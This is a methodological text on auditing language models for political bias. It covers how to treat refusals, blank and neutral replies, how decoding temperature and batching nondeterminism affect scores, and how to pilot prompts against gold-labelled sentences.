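Format errors, labels in the wrong language and unfinished replies are failures of the prompt, software or scoring rule, and the auditor can usually fix them. Refusals, statements of no opinion and two-sided answers are real model behaviour that the test cannot record.

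The classification of a two-sided answer can depend on the task. In a sentiment audit, it is usually wrong because the sentence has a gold label. On the Political Compass Test, it may accurately reflect the model's default response, and it is invalid only because the test has no neutral option.

Prompts that describe events need a seventh code, for rejected premises. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) had seven open models analyse invented conflicts between two countries, swapping the aggressor and the target. For countries in real conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of pairs.

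Disclaimers need a separate column from refusals, because a model may say it is an AI and then answer anyway. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one dataset, 36 of the 297 scored replies opened with such a disclaimer. A program that treats every "As an AI" as a refusal would discard these answers.

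Small errors in the detection program can also distort the comparison. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their first search pattern missed 20 refusals by Llama 3.1 8B that contained a curly apostrophe. All 20 were about North Koreans. Counting them raised the model's refusal rate for prompts about North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the replies that the program did not flag as refusals, as well as a sample of those it did.

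Blank replies are easy to miss too. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, collected 148,302 texts about Swedish policy proposals from six models. Of these, 1,952 were blank. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 1,720 of the blanks, and nearly all of those had reached the token limit, probably because the model had used up its tokens on hidden reasoning. The collection software recorded the blanks as successful because the interface returned no error, and the researchers found them only in a later check. If they had counted blanks as refusals, DeepSeek's refusal rate would have been about 10 percent instead of 3.

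### Forced and unforced answers in 2024

The best-known measurements of invalid responses are outdated, since they come from models tested in January 2024. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test and counted a reply as valid only if it chose exactly one of the four options. They ran the test without any instruction to choose, then with four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

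| Model | Valid replies, unforced | Valid replies, forced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or none |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None for one, 1 of 62 for the other | At least 80.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Higher with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Higher with plain instructions, but not with threats |
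| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most with the mildest instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% |

The researchers then examined 100 of the unforced invalid replies. In 95 percent, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion. They also coded what else each reply contained, and found that 63 percent argued both sides, 22 percent argued one side and 6 percent refused to answer. Most of the replies therefore discussed the proposition without choosing an option. The refusal figure is rough because the two annotators disagreed about 18 replies, and in 10 of those only one annotator saw a refusal.

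Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when a prompt forces it to, the side it takes is weak evidence of its normal behaviour. This is a strong objection to questionnaires that force an answer, which 10 of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used. The objection is weaker for sentiment classification, where users want a label anyway.

Forcing also affects what researchers can test. Political Compass coordinates require valid answers, so researchers could not have computed them from GPT-3.5's unforced replies. Röttger and colleagues therefore used the job-loss instruction when they measured how rewording the question changed the model's coordinates, and their result describes the model under that pressure.

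### Invalid responses in newer models

Outright refusals are rare in several recent tests. In the Swedish study, which collected replies in July and August 2026, refusal rates were 0.1 percent for Mistral Large, 0.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest, 0.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. eWeek reports that refusal rates in Anthropic's 2025 test of paired political requests were 3 to 5 percent for Claude models, nearly zero for Grok 4 and 9 percent for Llama 4.

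Other tasks produce more refusals. Abboud and colleagues gave seven models tasks that included defending a country accused of war crimes, and several of the models refused frequently. In Kashif and colleagues' two datasets, the older Llama 3.1 8B refused 52.5 percent and 75.8 percent of the prompts.

Neutral answers may now be a bigger problem than refusals for fixed-label questionnaires. In the Swedish study, GPT Chat Latest almost never refused, but at least half of its texts were neutral or balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. None of these studies repeats the 2024 unforced test, so the share of valid replies current models would give on it is unknown.

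The wording of the question also affects how often models give unclear answers. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, direct questions about 24 disputes. The stance was unclear in only one of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Many of the questions were yes-or-no questions or listed two sides, which encourages models to pick one. The researchers also took the majority stance across three wordings, so an occasional neutral reply would not show in the results.

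### How missing replies create or hide a gap

Dropping invalid responses is harmless if they are a random sample of all replies. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which studied survey answers written by models, gives the standard terms for missing data. Data are missing completely at random if nothing systematic explains the gaps. They are missing at random if something the researcher has recorded, such as the position of a question, explains the gaps, and the analysis can then correct for it. They are missing not at random if the missing answer itself affects whether it is missing, which is harder to handle. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) classifies models' neutral replies to questions about race as missing not at random.

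Suppose a model would label 300 of 1,000 sentences negative (−1), 400 neutral (0) and 300 positive (+1) whichever politician they name, so there is no sentiment gap. If the model refuses to label 150 of the sentences it would have called positive when they name a far-right politician, dropping those refusals creates a gap by lowering the far-right average from 0 to −0.18 across the remaining 850 replies.

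Refusals can also hide a bias. If a model would label 450 far-right sentences negative (−1), 400 neutral (0) and 150 positive (+1), the average is −0.30. If it refuses to label 300 of the sentences it would have called negative, the remaining 700 average zero.

Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused more prompts about North Koreans than about Americans. When asked how it would feel about a person in various social situations, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none of the prompts. Deleting the refusals removed this difference from the audit.

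Scoring the refusals did not reveal the difference in treatment. One judge model flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. A polite refusal contains little biased language, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated. One word list seemed to detect the disparity, but only because it contained the word "can", which the software had extracted from "can't".

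Naming politicians or parties in a prompt can have similar effects. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) report in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* that, in election data from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku predicted Donald Trump's favourability but declined to predict Kamala Harris's. They had to exclude the model from the Harris analysis, so the two candidates' results came from different sets of models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that Mistral 8x7B left more questions unanswered when the prompt introduced political parties.

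Deleting whole questions can remove ones that are especially important to a political audit. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European survey respondents, excluded every question that at least one model refused completely, including the question about position on the left–right scale.

### Bounds on the missing replies

An auditor can calculate how much the missing replies could matter without guessing what they would have been. If v is the share of valid replies in a group and m is their average score on the scale from −1 to +1, the average over all replies must lie between these limits:

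lowest average = v × m − (1 − v)

highest average = v × m + (1 − v)

In a hypothetical audit with 1,000 replies per group, left-wing politicians have 980 valid replies with an average of +0.10, and far-right politicians have 850 with an average of −0.10. The gap among valid replies is 0.20.

| Group | Valid share × average | Missing share | Possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.098 | 0.02 | +0.078 to +0.118 |
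| Far right | −0.085 | 0.15 | −0.235 to +0.065 |

The gap could be as small as 0.078 − 0.065 = 0.013 or as large as 0.118 + 0.235 = 0.353, nearly twice the reported figure. The left-wing politicians score higher across this whole range. If only 830 far-right replies were valid, with the same average, the range would run from −0.01 to 0.37, so either group could have the higher score.

These limits are deliberately extreme, since they allow every missing far-right reply to be positive or every one to be negative. If the auditor has good reason to assume that the missing replies in each group average between −0.5 and +0.5, the range narrows to 0.10 to 0.27. The auditor should choose such an assumption before seeing the results. Neither range includes sampling error, which needs a separate calculation.

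When few replies are missing, the bounds are narrow enough to show which side the texts favor. In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3 gave 77 responses on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, three of which were refusals. The other 74 averaged −0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2. Whatever scores the three missing texts would have received, the average over all 77 would lie between −0.52 and −0.36, so Grok's texts opposed the proposal on balance.

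### What each remedy assumes

The table applies the common remedies to the same invented audit.

| Remedy | Gap | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop invalid replies | 0.20 | Missing replies would have the same average as the group's valid ones |
| Code them as neutral | 0.18 | A non-answer means the same as "neutral" |
| Retry | Depends on the new replies | A later reply shows the same tendency as the first |
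| Force a choice | Depends on the new replies | Pressure reveals a preference and does not create one |
| Report them separately | 0.20, with invalid rates of 2% and 15% | None about the missing scores, but the gap covers valid replies only |
| Give bounds | 0.01 to 0.35 | Every missing score would lie between −1 and +1 |
| Model answering and leaning separately | Depends on the statistical model | The model correctly describes which questions go unanswered |

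Retrying is appropriate for blank replies and format errors. At temperature zero, a model usually returns the same text for the same prompt, so the auditor has to change something, such as the token limit, and should make the same change on both sides of a comparison. When a reply in *Poli-Bias* got stuck in a loop, Abboud and colleagues regenerated both replies in the pair with random sampling.

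Retrying after a refusal is riskier because it can record an answer the model rarely gives. If a model refuses a prompt 90 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one answer in about 65 percent of cases, so the model would appear to answer usually in the final data. Recording the first reply and the number of attempts avoids this. Masking relies on the same assumption as a forced choice and leaves no refusals to count.

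Coding non-answers as neutral is most defensible for balanced replies to a questionnaire. Human surveys offer a partial precedent, since *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) gave most "don't know" answers the middle value of the scale but treated refusals as missing. Even a middle option is ambiguous. According to research cited in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), people choose it when they are undecided or do not want to reveal their view. In sentiment classification, "neutral" describes the sentence being classified, so coding a non-answer as neutral can be incorrect. If a test had equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive sentences, and the non-answers were spread evenly among them, coding every non-answer as neutral would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

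The best default is to report invalid responses as a separate outcome, because this shows differences in refusals without mixing them with sentiment. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the bias among completed answers. Bruinsma and colleagues included refusals in the shares of each response type but not in the position score. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also separates partial from full refusals and compares groups with a chi-square test, which checks whether differences in counts are larger than chance would explain.

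Sometimes the refusal rate is the main result. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) compared how often models refused to write critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions. Replacing refusals with forced answers would remove the behavior this study measured.

Reporting a separate refusal rate also helps explain a low bias score. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score in *Poli-Bias*, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which counted as treating the two countries alike. Refusals raised Qwen3.5-122B's score instead. It fell from 4.96 to 3.56 on the 15-point scale without the pairs that contained refusals, and to 3.27 without rejected premises. Much of the model's uneven treatment came from engaging with one version of a scenario and not the other, but some remained in the analysis it gave when it engaged with both.

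Auditors can also check whether their conclusion still holds when they treat the same data differently. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) repeated its comparison of human and simulated survey answers, this time counting human non-response as an extra category, and its conclusions held.

### Modelling non-answers separately

Item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the traits of respondents and the properties of questions together. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* applies it in two stages. The first models whether a language model answers a question at all, and the second estimates the political lean of the answers it gives. A common formula for the first stage is:

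P(answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to answer, b is how strongly the question discourages an answer, and a is how sharply the probability of answering changes with the difference between θ and b. For a model with θ = 0 and questions with a = 1, that probability is 0.73 for a mild question with b = −1 and 0.12 for a sensitive one with b = 2. The method can therefore distinguish a model that avoids most questions from one that happened to receive sensitive ones.

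Separating the stages matters most when the questionnaire includes an option not to answer. If a model chose that option on 90 of 100 questions, a conventional score would use only the other 10, which may be the least sensitive.

Item-response modelling needs many questions and several respondents, and it cannot recover a lean on questions that no model answers. It can also fail if a model answers when it would take one side and declines when it would take the other, because the method treats whether to answer and which side to take as separate stages. Offering an option to decline may also lead models to decline more often. For an audit of two political groups, separate invalid-response rates and bounds are easier to check, while item-response modelling is more useful for comparing many models on a long questionnaire.

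### Invalid responses in the sentiment audit

Elbouanani and colleagues chose their prompt partly for its low number of invalid responses. They also discarded some open models that were inaccurate or gave no usable output. Both decisions are practical when each model must answer millions of prompts, but they limit the findings to models that follow the required format.

Their pilot table reports only F1, so it does not show why a prompt failed. Mistral 7B scored 0.24 in Arabic with six examples, which could reflect wrong labels, unreadable replies or both. Better examples might fix wrong labels, while a better parser might be enough to recover unreadable replies. Reporting the rate of invalid replies next to F1 would have separated the two problems.

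The main audit's prompt, with its nine one-word answers, probably produced few invalid responses. But even low invalid rates matter when the gap between the two groups is small. If the gap is 0.10 when invalid responses are coded as neutral, its direction is certain only if the two groups' invalid rates add up to less than 10 percent.

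## Choosing the decoding setting and what temperature zero hides

Even a valid label depends on how the software picks it from the model's probabilities. Many auditors set the temperature to zero, which returns the most probable label without showing how probable the others were. This can make a tiny difference between two politicians look large, or hide a large difference.

### How temperature works

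A model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ / T) / (e^(z₁ / T) + e^(z₂ / T) + … + e^(zₙ / T))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the lead of the most probable token, and higher ones reduce it. The table shows the effect on a model that gives "negative" a slight lead.

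| Temperature | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.345 | 0.268 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.094 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

As T approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1, however small its lead. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

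Auditors like greedy decoding because the same prompt should return the same label each time, which lets other researchers check the result. It also saves compute, since each prompt needs only one reply. If Elbouanani and colleagues had collected ten replies to each prompt, they would have had nearly 250 million replies instead of nearly 25 million.

A fixed answer per prompt also suits their inconsistency score, which measures how much the labels vary across names. If a model gives "negative", "neutral" and "positive" probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for a sentence, whichever name it contains, greedy decoding returns "neutral" every time and the inconsistency is correctly zero. If the auditor instead drew one label at random for each name, the score would be about 0.92 bits, all of it due to chance.

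### Two comparisons between politicians

With the usual coding, a sentence's expected score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". The table compares the expected score with the greedy score for two invented pairs of politicians, A with B and C with D. Each pair appears in the same sentence.

| Politician | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Greedy score | Expected score |
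|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.35 |

The expected scores for A and B differ by only 0.02 points, but their greedy scores differ by a full point. C and D get the same greedy score, although the model is four times as likely to choose "negative" for D as for C.

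Averaging over many sentences reduces the exaggeration if few of them are close to a tie. If 5 sentences in 100 resemble the comparison of A and B and the rest show no difference, the average gap is 0.05 with greedy decoding and 0.001 with expected scores. But averaging does not recover a difference that greedy decoding hides. If 60 in 100 resemble the comparison of C and D and the rest show no difference, the average gap is still zero with greedy decoding, while it is 0.21 with expected scores.

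The greedy gap is sometimes the right one to report. If a media-monitoring tool uses greedy labels, its users will see "negative" for A and "neutral" for B, and an audit of that tool should record the difference. But the expected score is a better measure of the model's underlying tendency.

In an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the measured effect of a prompt depended strongly on the scoring rule. They told models to answer yes-or-no questions as a political consultant with a left-wing or right-wing position, then scored the replies in two ways. Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted markedly between the two positions when the researchers counted the most probable answers. The shift was much weaker, even for these models, when they averaged the probability of "yes". This could happen if "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely on many questions, so that a small change in probability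 reversed the answer.

For the two GPT-5 models, the sampling method may explain part of the difference. Their interface gave no token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times at the maximum temperature and estimated the probability of "yes" from the answers. Temperatures above 1 pull probabilities toward each other. At a temperature of 2, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25, so a shift of 0.80 shrinks to 0.50. An auditor who estimates probabilities by sampling should therefore use a temperature of 1 if the interface allows it.

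### Response entropy and prompt sensitivity

A political score can vary because the model is undecided under a given prompt, or because different prompts lead to different answers. Debevc and colleagues separate these with the law of total variance:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is a coordinate on the Political Compass Test and s is one version of the prompt. The first term, which they call response entropy, is the variance of the coordinate under a single prompt, averaged over all prompts. It shows how much the score would change if an auditor sampled answers again with the same prompt. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is the variance of the expected coordinate across prompts.

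The probabilities for A and B can illustrate the formula if we treat them as belonging to one politician under two wordings of the prompt, each used half the time. At a temperature of 1, the variance of the score is 0.66 − 0.06² = 0.6564 under the first wording and 0.64 − 0.04² = 0.6384 under the second, and the response entropy is the average of the two. The expected scores, −0.06 and −0.04, are each 0.01 from their mean, so the prompt sensitivity is 0.01² = 0.0001.

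| | Temperature 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Response entropy | 0.6474 | 0 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 0.0001 | 0.2500 |
| Total variance | 0.6475 | 0.2500 |

Under greedy decoding, repeating either prompt always gives the same label, so the response entropy is zero and an auditor who only repeated one prompt would see no variation. But the two wordings now give −1 and 0, and the prompt sensitivity is 2,500 times as large.

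A model's answers to a real questionnaire can vary a lot between sampled runs. Debevc and colleagues calculated that the scores of a model answering at random would have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. A single run could therefore place such a model well away from the centre by chance.

### The temperature sweep

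Debevc and colleagues recalculated the coordinates of their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They also had the models answer as political personas, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian. They treated the spread between the personas' average coordinates as the signal, because a useful measurement should distinguish the personas. They measured noise as total volatility, which combines response entropy with the prompt sensitivity that remained after they accounted for known factors such as language.

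In the sweep, total volatility stayed roughly flat as the temperature changed, while response entropy increased at higher temperatures and prompt sensitivity increased at lower ones. Greedy decoding lowered the total in the invented example, which has only one item. Over 62 propositions, random draws partly cancel out, but a change of prompt can push many answers in the same direction. This may be why greedy decoding did not lower the total in the sweep.

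The size of the effect depended on the model family. The curves for the Gemma 3 models were fairly flat even at temperature zero, which the researchers suggest could reflect overconfidence from later training. The Qwen 3 models changed much more. At a temperature of 1, their scores were more sensitive to the prompt on the economic axis than on the social axis, and the reverse was true with greedy decoding. Temperature zero may therefore hide more uncertainty in one model than in another.

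Debevc and colleagues recommend setting the temperature to 1 and using the full probabilities of the answers. They argue that this maximises the signal, avoids inflating prompt sensitivity, and produces noise on the two axes in proportions that match the structure of the test. The claim about the signal conflicts with their own results, in which the signal was strongest at temperature zero and fell steadily as the temperature rose.

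That finding supports using a low temperature. If total volatility is flat across temperatures and the signal is strongest near zero, a single greedy run should distinguish the personas better than a single sampled run. But this advantage shrinks or disappears when the auditor has the full probabilities. The auditor can then compute the expected coordinate exactly, so response entropy adds no error. The remaining error comes from prompt sensitivity, which is lower at a temperature of 1.

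A stronger signal is also not necessarily more accurate, since greedy decoding can enlarge a real but tiny difference, as it did with A and B. The sweep measured differences between personas the researchers had requested, not differences in how a model treats left-wing and right-wing politicians, so it does not show how temperature would change the gap in a sentiment audit.

Expected scores can mislead an auditor who is comparing versions of a model, because a more confident version will have more extreme scores even if the most probable answers are the same. Debevc and colleagues therefore used the most probable answers, which temperature does not change, to check whether a model's choices on individual propositions were consistent across quantization levels (versions that store the model's parameters with fewer bits). Their consistency measures differed by at most 0.05 between the levels.

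### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding should return the same text every time, but it often doesn't. The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its calculations. The same batch gives the same result, but a user can't see or control how many other requests arrive at the same time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable, does not help because the seed does not control the batch.

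*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists another cause, software that adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab considers this unimportant in ordinary use because language models rarely add numbers this way.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

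A one-word label ends long before the 103rd token, so it has far fewer chances to change than an essay. But it can still change if two labels are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, alone and in batches of 32, and compared the most probable token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed that token at 62 positions, or 0.19 percent, while running the text alone twice changed it at none.

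All 62 changes occurred where the logits of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. For politician A, the difference between "negative" and "neutral" is ln(0.36/0.34) = 0.057, just outside that range. The researchers ran this test in float16, a 16-bit number format. With bfloat16, a common format that keeps fewer digits, the disturbances were eight times as large, so A's label could easily change. In a separate comparison of formats, batching changed 45 positions with float16, 320 with bfloat16 and none with 32-bit numbers.

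Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements of 0.3 to 1.3 percent in larger models. Elbouanani and colleagues used 593,550 prompts for each model and language, so rates between 0.19 and 1.3 percent would change roughly 1,100 to 7,700 labels. This estimate is rough because near-ties may be more or less common among sentiment labels than in ordinary text.

If these changes affect all politicians equally, they will largely cancel out in the group averages. But they could create a false gap if server conditions differed between groups, for instance if the auditor sent all the left-wing names at night and all the right-wing names at midday. Shuffling the prompts before sending them prevents this and requires no extra queries.

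Sending one prompt several times is a poor test of repeatability. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching had no effect on 512-token text at any tested batch size, but it did affect 384-token text in batches of 8 or 16. The auditor should instead repeat a random sample of the real prompts, at different times of day if the model runs on someone else's server.

Expected scores also vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on several types of processor and found that batching noticeably changed token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. However, a small change in probability moves an expected score only slightly, while it can move a greedy score by a full point.

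Auditors who run a model themselves can remove the problem with software that keeps the order of additions fixed, which made all 1,000 of the Feynman texts identical. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, this software took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 replies, compared with 26 seconds for the standard version. Auditors can also use 32-bit numbers, but this roughly doubles the memory and computation required.

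Neither method is available to someone using a hosted model, and the provider may also change the model. Some providers offer dated versions, such as the gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 that Bianchi and colleagues tested, but the batch size can still vary within a dated version. Recording the version and the dates of the audit helps others interpret a failed replication.

### What providers still allow

Some frontier models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. It warns that some values return an error. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar restrictions. As recently as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic accepted either temperature or top_p, but not both.

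OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores these settings, without returning an error, when used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. An old audit script would run normally, and its author could report results "at temperature zero" that actually came from random sampling. Auditors can quickly check for this by sending the same uncertain prompts 20 times. Frequent changes of label suggest that the setting has no effect, since batching changes only a small share of answers.

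Other features of Claude Fable 5.2 affect audits as well:

- Users cannot turn reasoning off. The model determines when and how much to reason, and users can adjust only how deeply. Any reasoning counts toward the token limit, so a limit meant for a one-word label can produce a blank.
- Users cannot write the opening words of the reply, which rules out adding "My answer is" in the model's own turn.
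- Most users can still require a reply in a fixed JSON format, so they can restrict the answer to a list of labels.

Temperature rules differ between providers and between models from the same provider. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code that sets the temperature to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the sample does not cover Gemini 4. An auditor has to check the documentation for the exact model under test.

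Auditors can still set the temperature of models with downloadable weights, such as Gemma and Qwen, and see the token probabilities that many companies withhold. Even full access would not be enough for models that reason before answering, because the label probabilities depend on the preceding reasoning, and a different chain of reasoning could lead to a different answer.

The usual alternative is to sample complete replies several times and count the labels. If p is the true probability of a label and n is the number of replies, the standard error of the estimate is:

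SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.5, an estimate of that probability from ten replies has a standard error of 0.16, which is too large to conclude much about one question. Averaged over 100 questions, the number on each axis in Bianchi and colleagues' test, the standard error falls to 0.016. An audit that compares large groups therefore doesn't need many replies to each prompt. For a fixed number of requests, adding sentences or politicians usually makes the group averages more precise than repeating the same prompts does, because it also reduces the error from the choice of items.

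Repeating the prompts can be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. If each of the 593,550 prompts had 500 tokens and each reply had 200, one pass in one language would cost about $7,100 and ten passes about $71,000, before any discount for reusing parts of the prompt.

### A rule for choosing

An auditor testing a product or research tool with a known decoding setting should use that setting, because it produces the labels that people will see. Greedy scores are the right primary result mainly when the product or tool itself uses greedy decoding.

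Expected scores at a temperature of 1 are the better choice for measuring the model's tendencies if its probabilities are available and the most probable labels match the answers it writes. The same calculation also gives the greedy labels, so the auditor can report both the expected gap and the greedy gap. A greedy gap much larger than the expected gap suggests that many sentences are close to a tie, while a much smaller one suggests that greedy decoding is hiding a difference.

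If the probabilities are not available, or the model reasons before answering, the auditor should sample replies at a temperature of 1, or at the provider's default if the temperature cannot be set. In a large audit, one reply per prompt is enough to estimate the group averages. Collecting ten or more replies to each prompt in a random subset, with equal numbers of prompts from each political group, will show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

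Greedy decoding is still a reasonable compromise when the model supports it and the budget allows only one reply per prompt, especially if the score measures inconsistency between names. The auditor should then use some of the savings to test other wordings of the prompt, because the uncertainty that greedy decoding hides appears only when the prompt changes.

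## Testing the prompt against known answers before the audit

Choices about examples, labels and decoding combine into dozens of possible prompts, and an auditor has to pick one before knowing how it will affect the political scores. The auditor can first test the candidates on a small set of items with gold labels. This pilot shows whether the model can do the task at all and whether its mistakes fall mainly on one political group.

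Accuracy can vary widely even among prompts with the same meaning. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 percent across the versions, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2 to 75.6 percent. The task was not political and both models are old, so the range may be narrower in a current audit. But an auditor who tries only one wording can't tell whether it is one of the more accurate ones.

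### A pilot in seven steps

1. Draw sentences that people have already labelled, covering every label and language in the audit.
2. Put some of them in a development set, for choosing the prompt, and set the rest aside as a held-out set. Keep any sentence that serves as a solved example out of both.
3. Write several candidate prompts that differ in wording as well as in the number of examples.
4. Run every candidate on the development set. Record the accuracy for each label and the share of invalid replies, separately for each model and language.
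5. Put left-wing and right-wing names in the same sentences and compare the errors.
6. Choose a prompt by a rule written down before step 4, and stop editing it.
7. Run the frozen prompt on the held-out set and publish the result, whatever it is.

The gold labels in step 1 may themselves be politically biased. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used language models to repeat an earlier experiment on how party names affect human coders. The humans were biased only when a statement came from an extreme party, while the models were biased even for centre-left and centre-right parties. If human coders judged far-right politicians too harshly, a model with the same bias would look accurate. The auditor can check for this by asking new annotators to label a sample with the names hidden.

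Step 2 prevents leakage, which occurs when the model or the auditor has already seen the test answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that leakage inflates agreement with the gold labels. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) tested the written labelling rules for two political datasets, keeping the examples they used to revise the rules separate from those they used to test them. They used 573 news reports about political violence in Pakistan to find problems and another 1,045 to test their revisions, and they never used results from the second set to revise the rules again.

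Tai and Li also read five to ten texts for each common type of error before changing anything. They looked for four causes:

- The model misapplied a clear rule.
- The gold label was wrong or inconsistent.
- The written rule was unclear.
- The rules did not settle the question at all.

They revised the rules only when the wording was unclear. The revisions reduced the targeted errors on held-out texts in both datasets, but some helped only one of the two models tested. This is a good reason to pilot every model in the audit.

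This kind of reading would have improved Elbouanani and colleagues' prompt, which defines "negative" only as "Negative sentiment" and gives no rule for cases such as criticism that the sentence merely reports. Human annotators often learn such rules in training, but a language model has only the rules written in the prompt. Tai and Li describe a dataset whose original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43.

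### Equal F1, unequal errors

An audit's results depend on which politicians the prompt's errors affect. F1 pools all the errors, so having the highest F1 is not enough reason to choose a prompt in step 6.

Suppose a pilot has 120 sentences, 60 about left-wing politicians and 60 about right-wing ones. Each group has 20 negative, 20 neutral and 20 positive sentences. Two prompts, A and B, produce the same confusion table, which counts how often each gold label received each model label:

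| Gold label | Model: negative | Model: neutral | Model: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Both prompts have an average F1 of 0.90, and both make the same 12 errors, labelling neutral sentences as negative. The difference appears only when the auditor splits the table by political group:

| | Prompt A, left | Prompt A, right | Prompt B, left | Prompt B, right |
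|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences labelled negative | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Average score | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The correct average is zero for both groups. Prompt A makes scores slightly too low in both groups but produces no gap between them, while prompt B produces a gap of 0.20. A third prompt with a lower F1 could still produce no gap if its errors were spread evenly across the groups.

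The averages here are also signed errors, calculated as the mean of the model's score minus the gold score. When the auditor reports them by group, they show whether the model errs in opposite directions for different groups. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) used signed errors to compare simulated social networks with survey data. Three models overestimated Democratic voters' contact with Democrats and underestimated Republican voters' contact with Democrats, so an average over all voters would have hidden part of the error.

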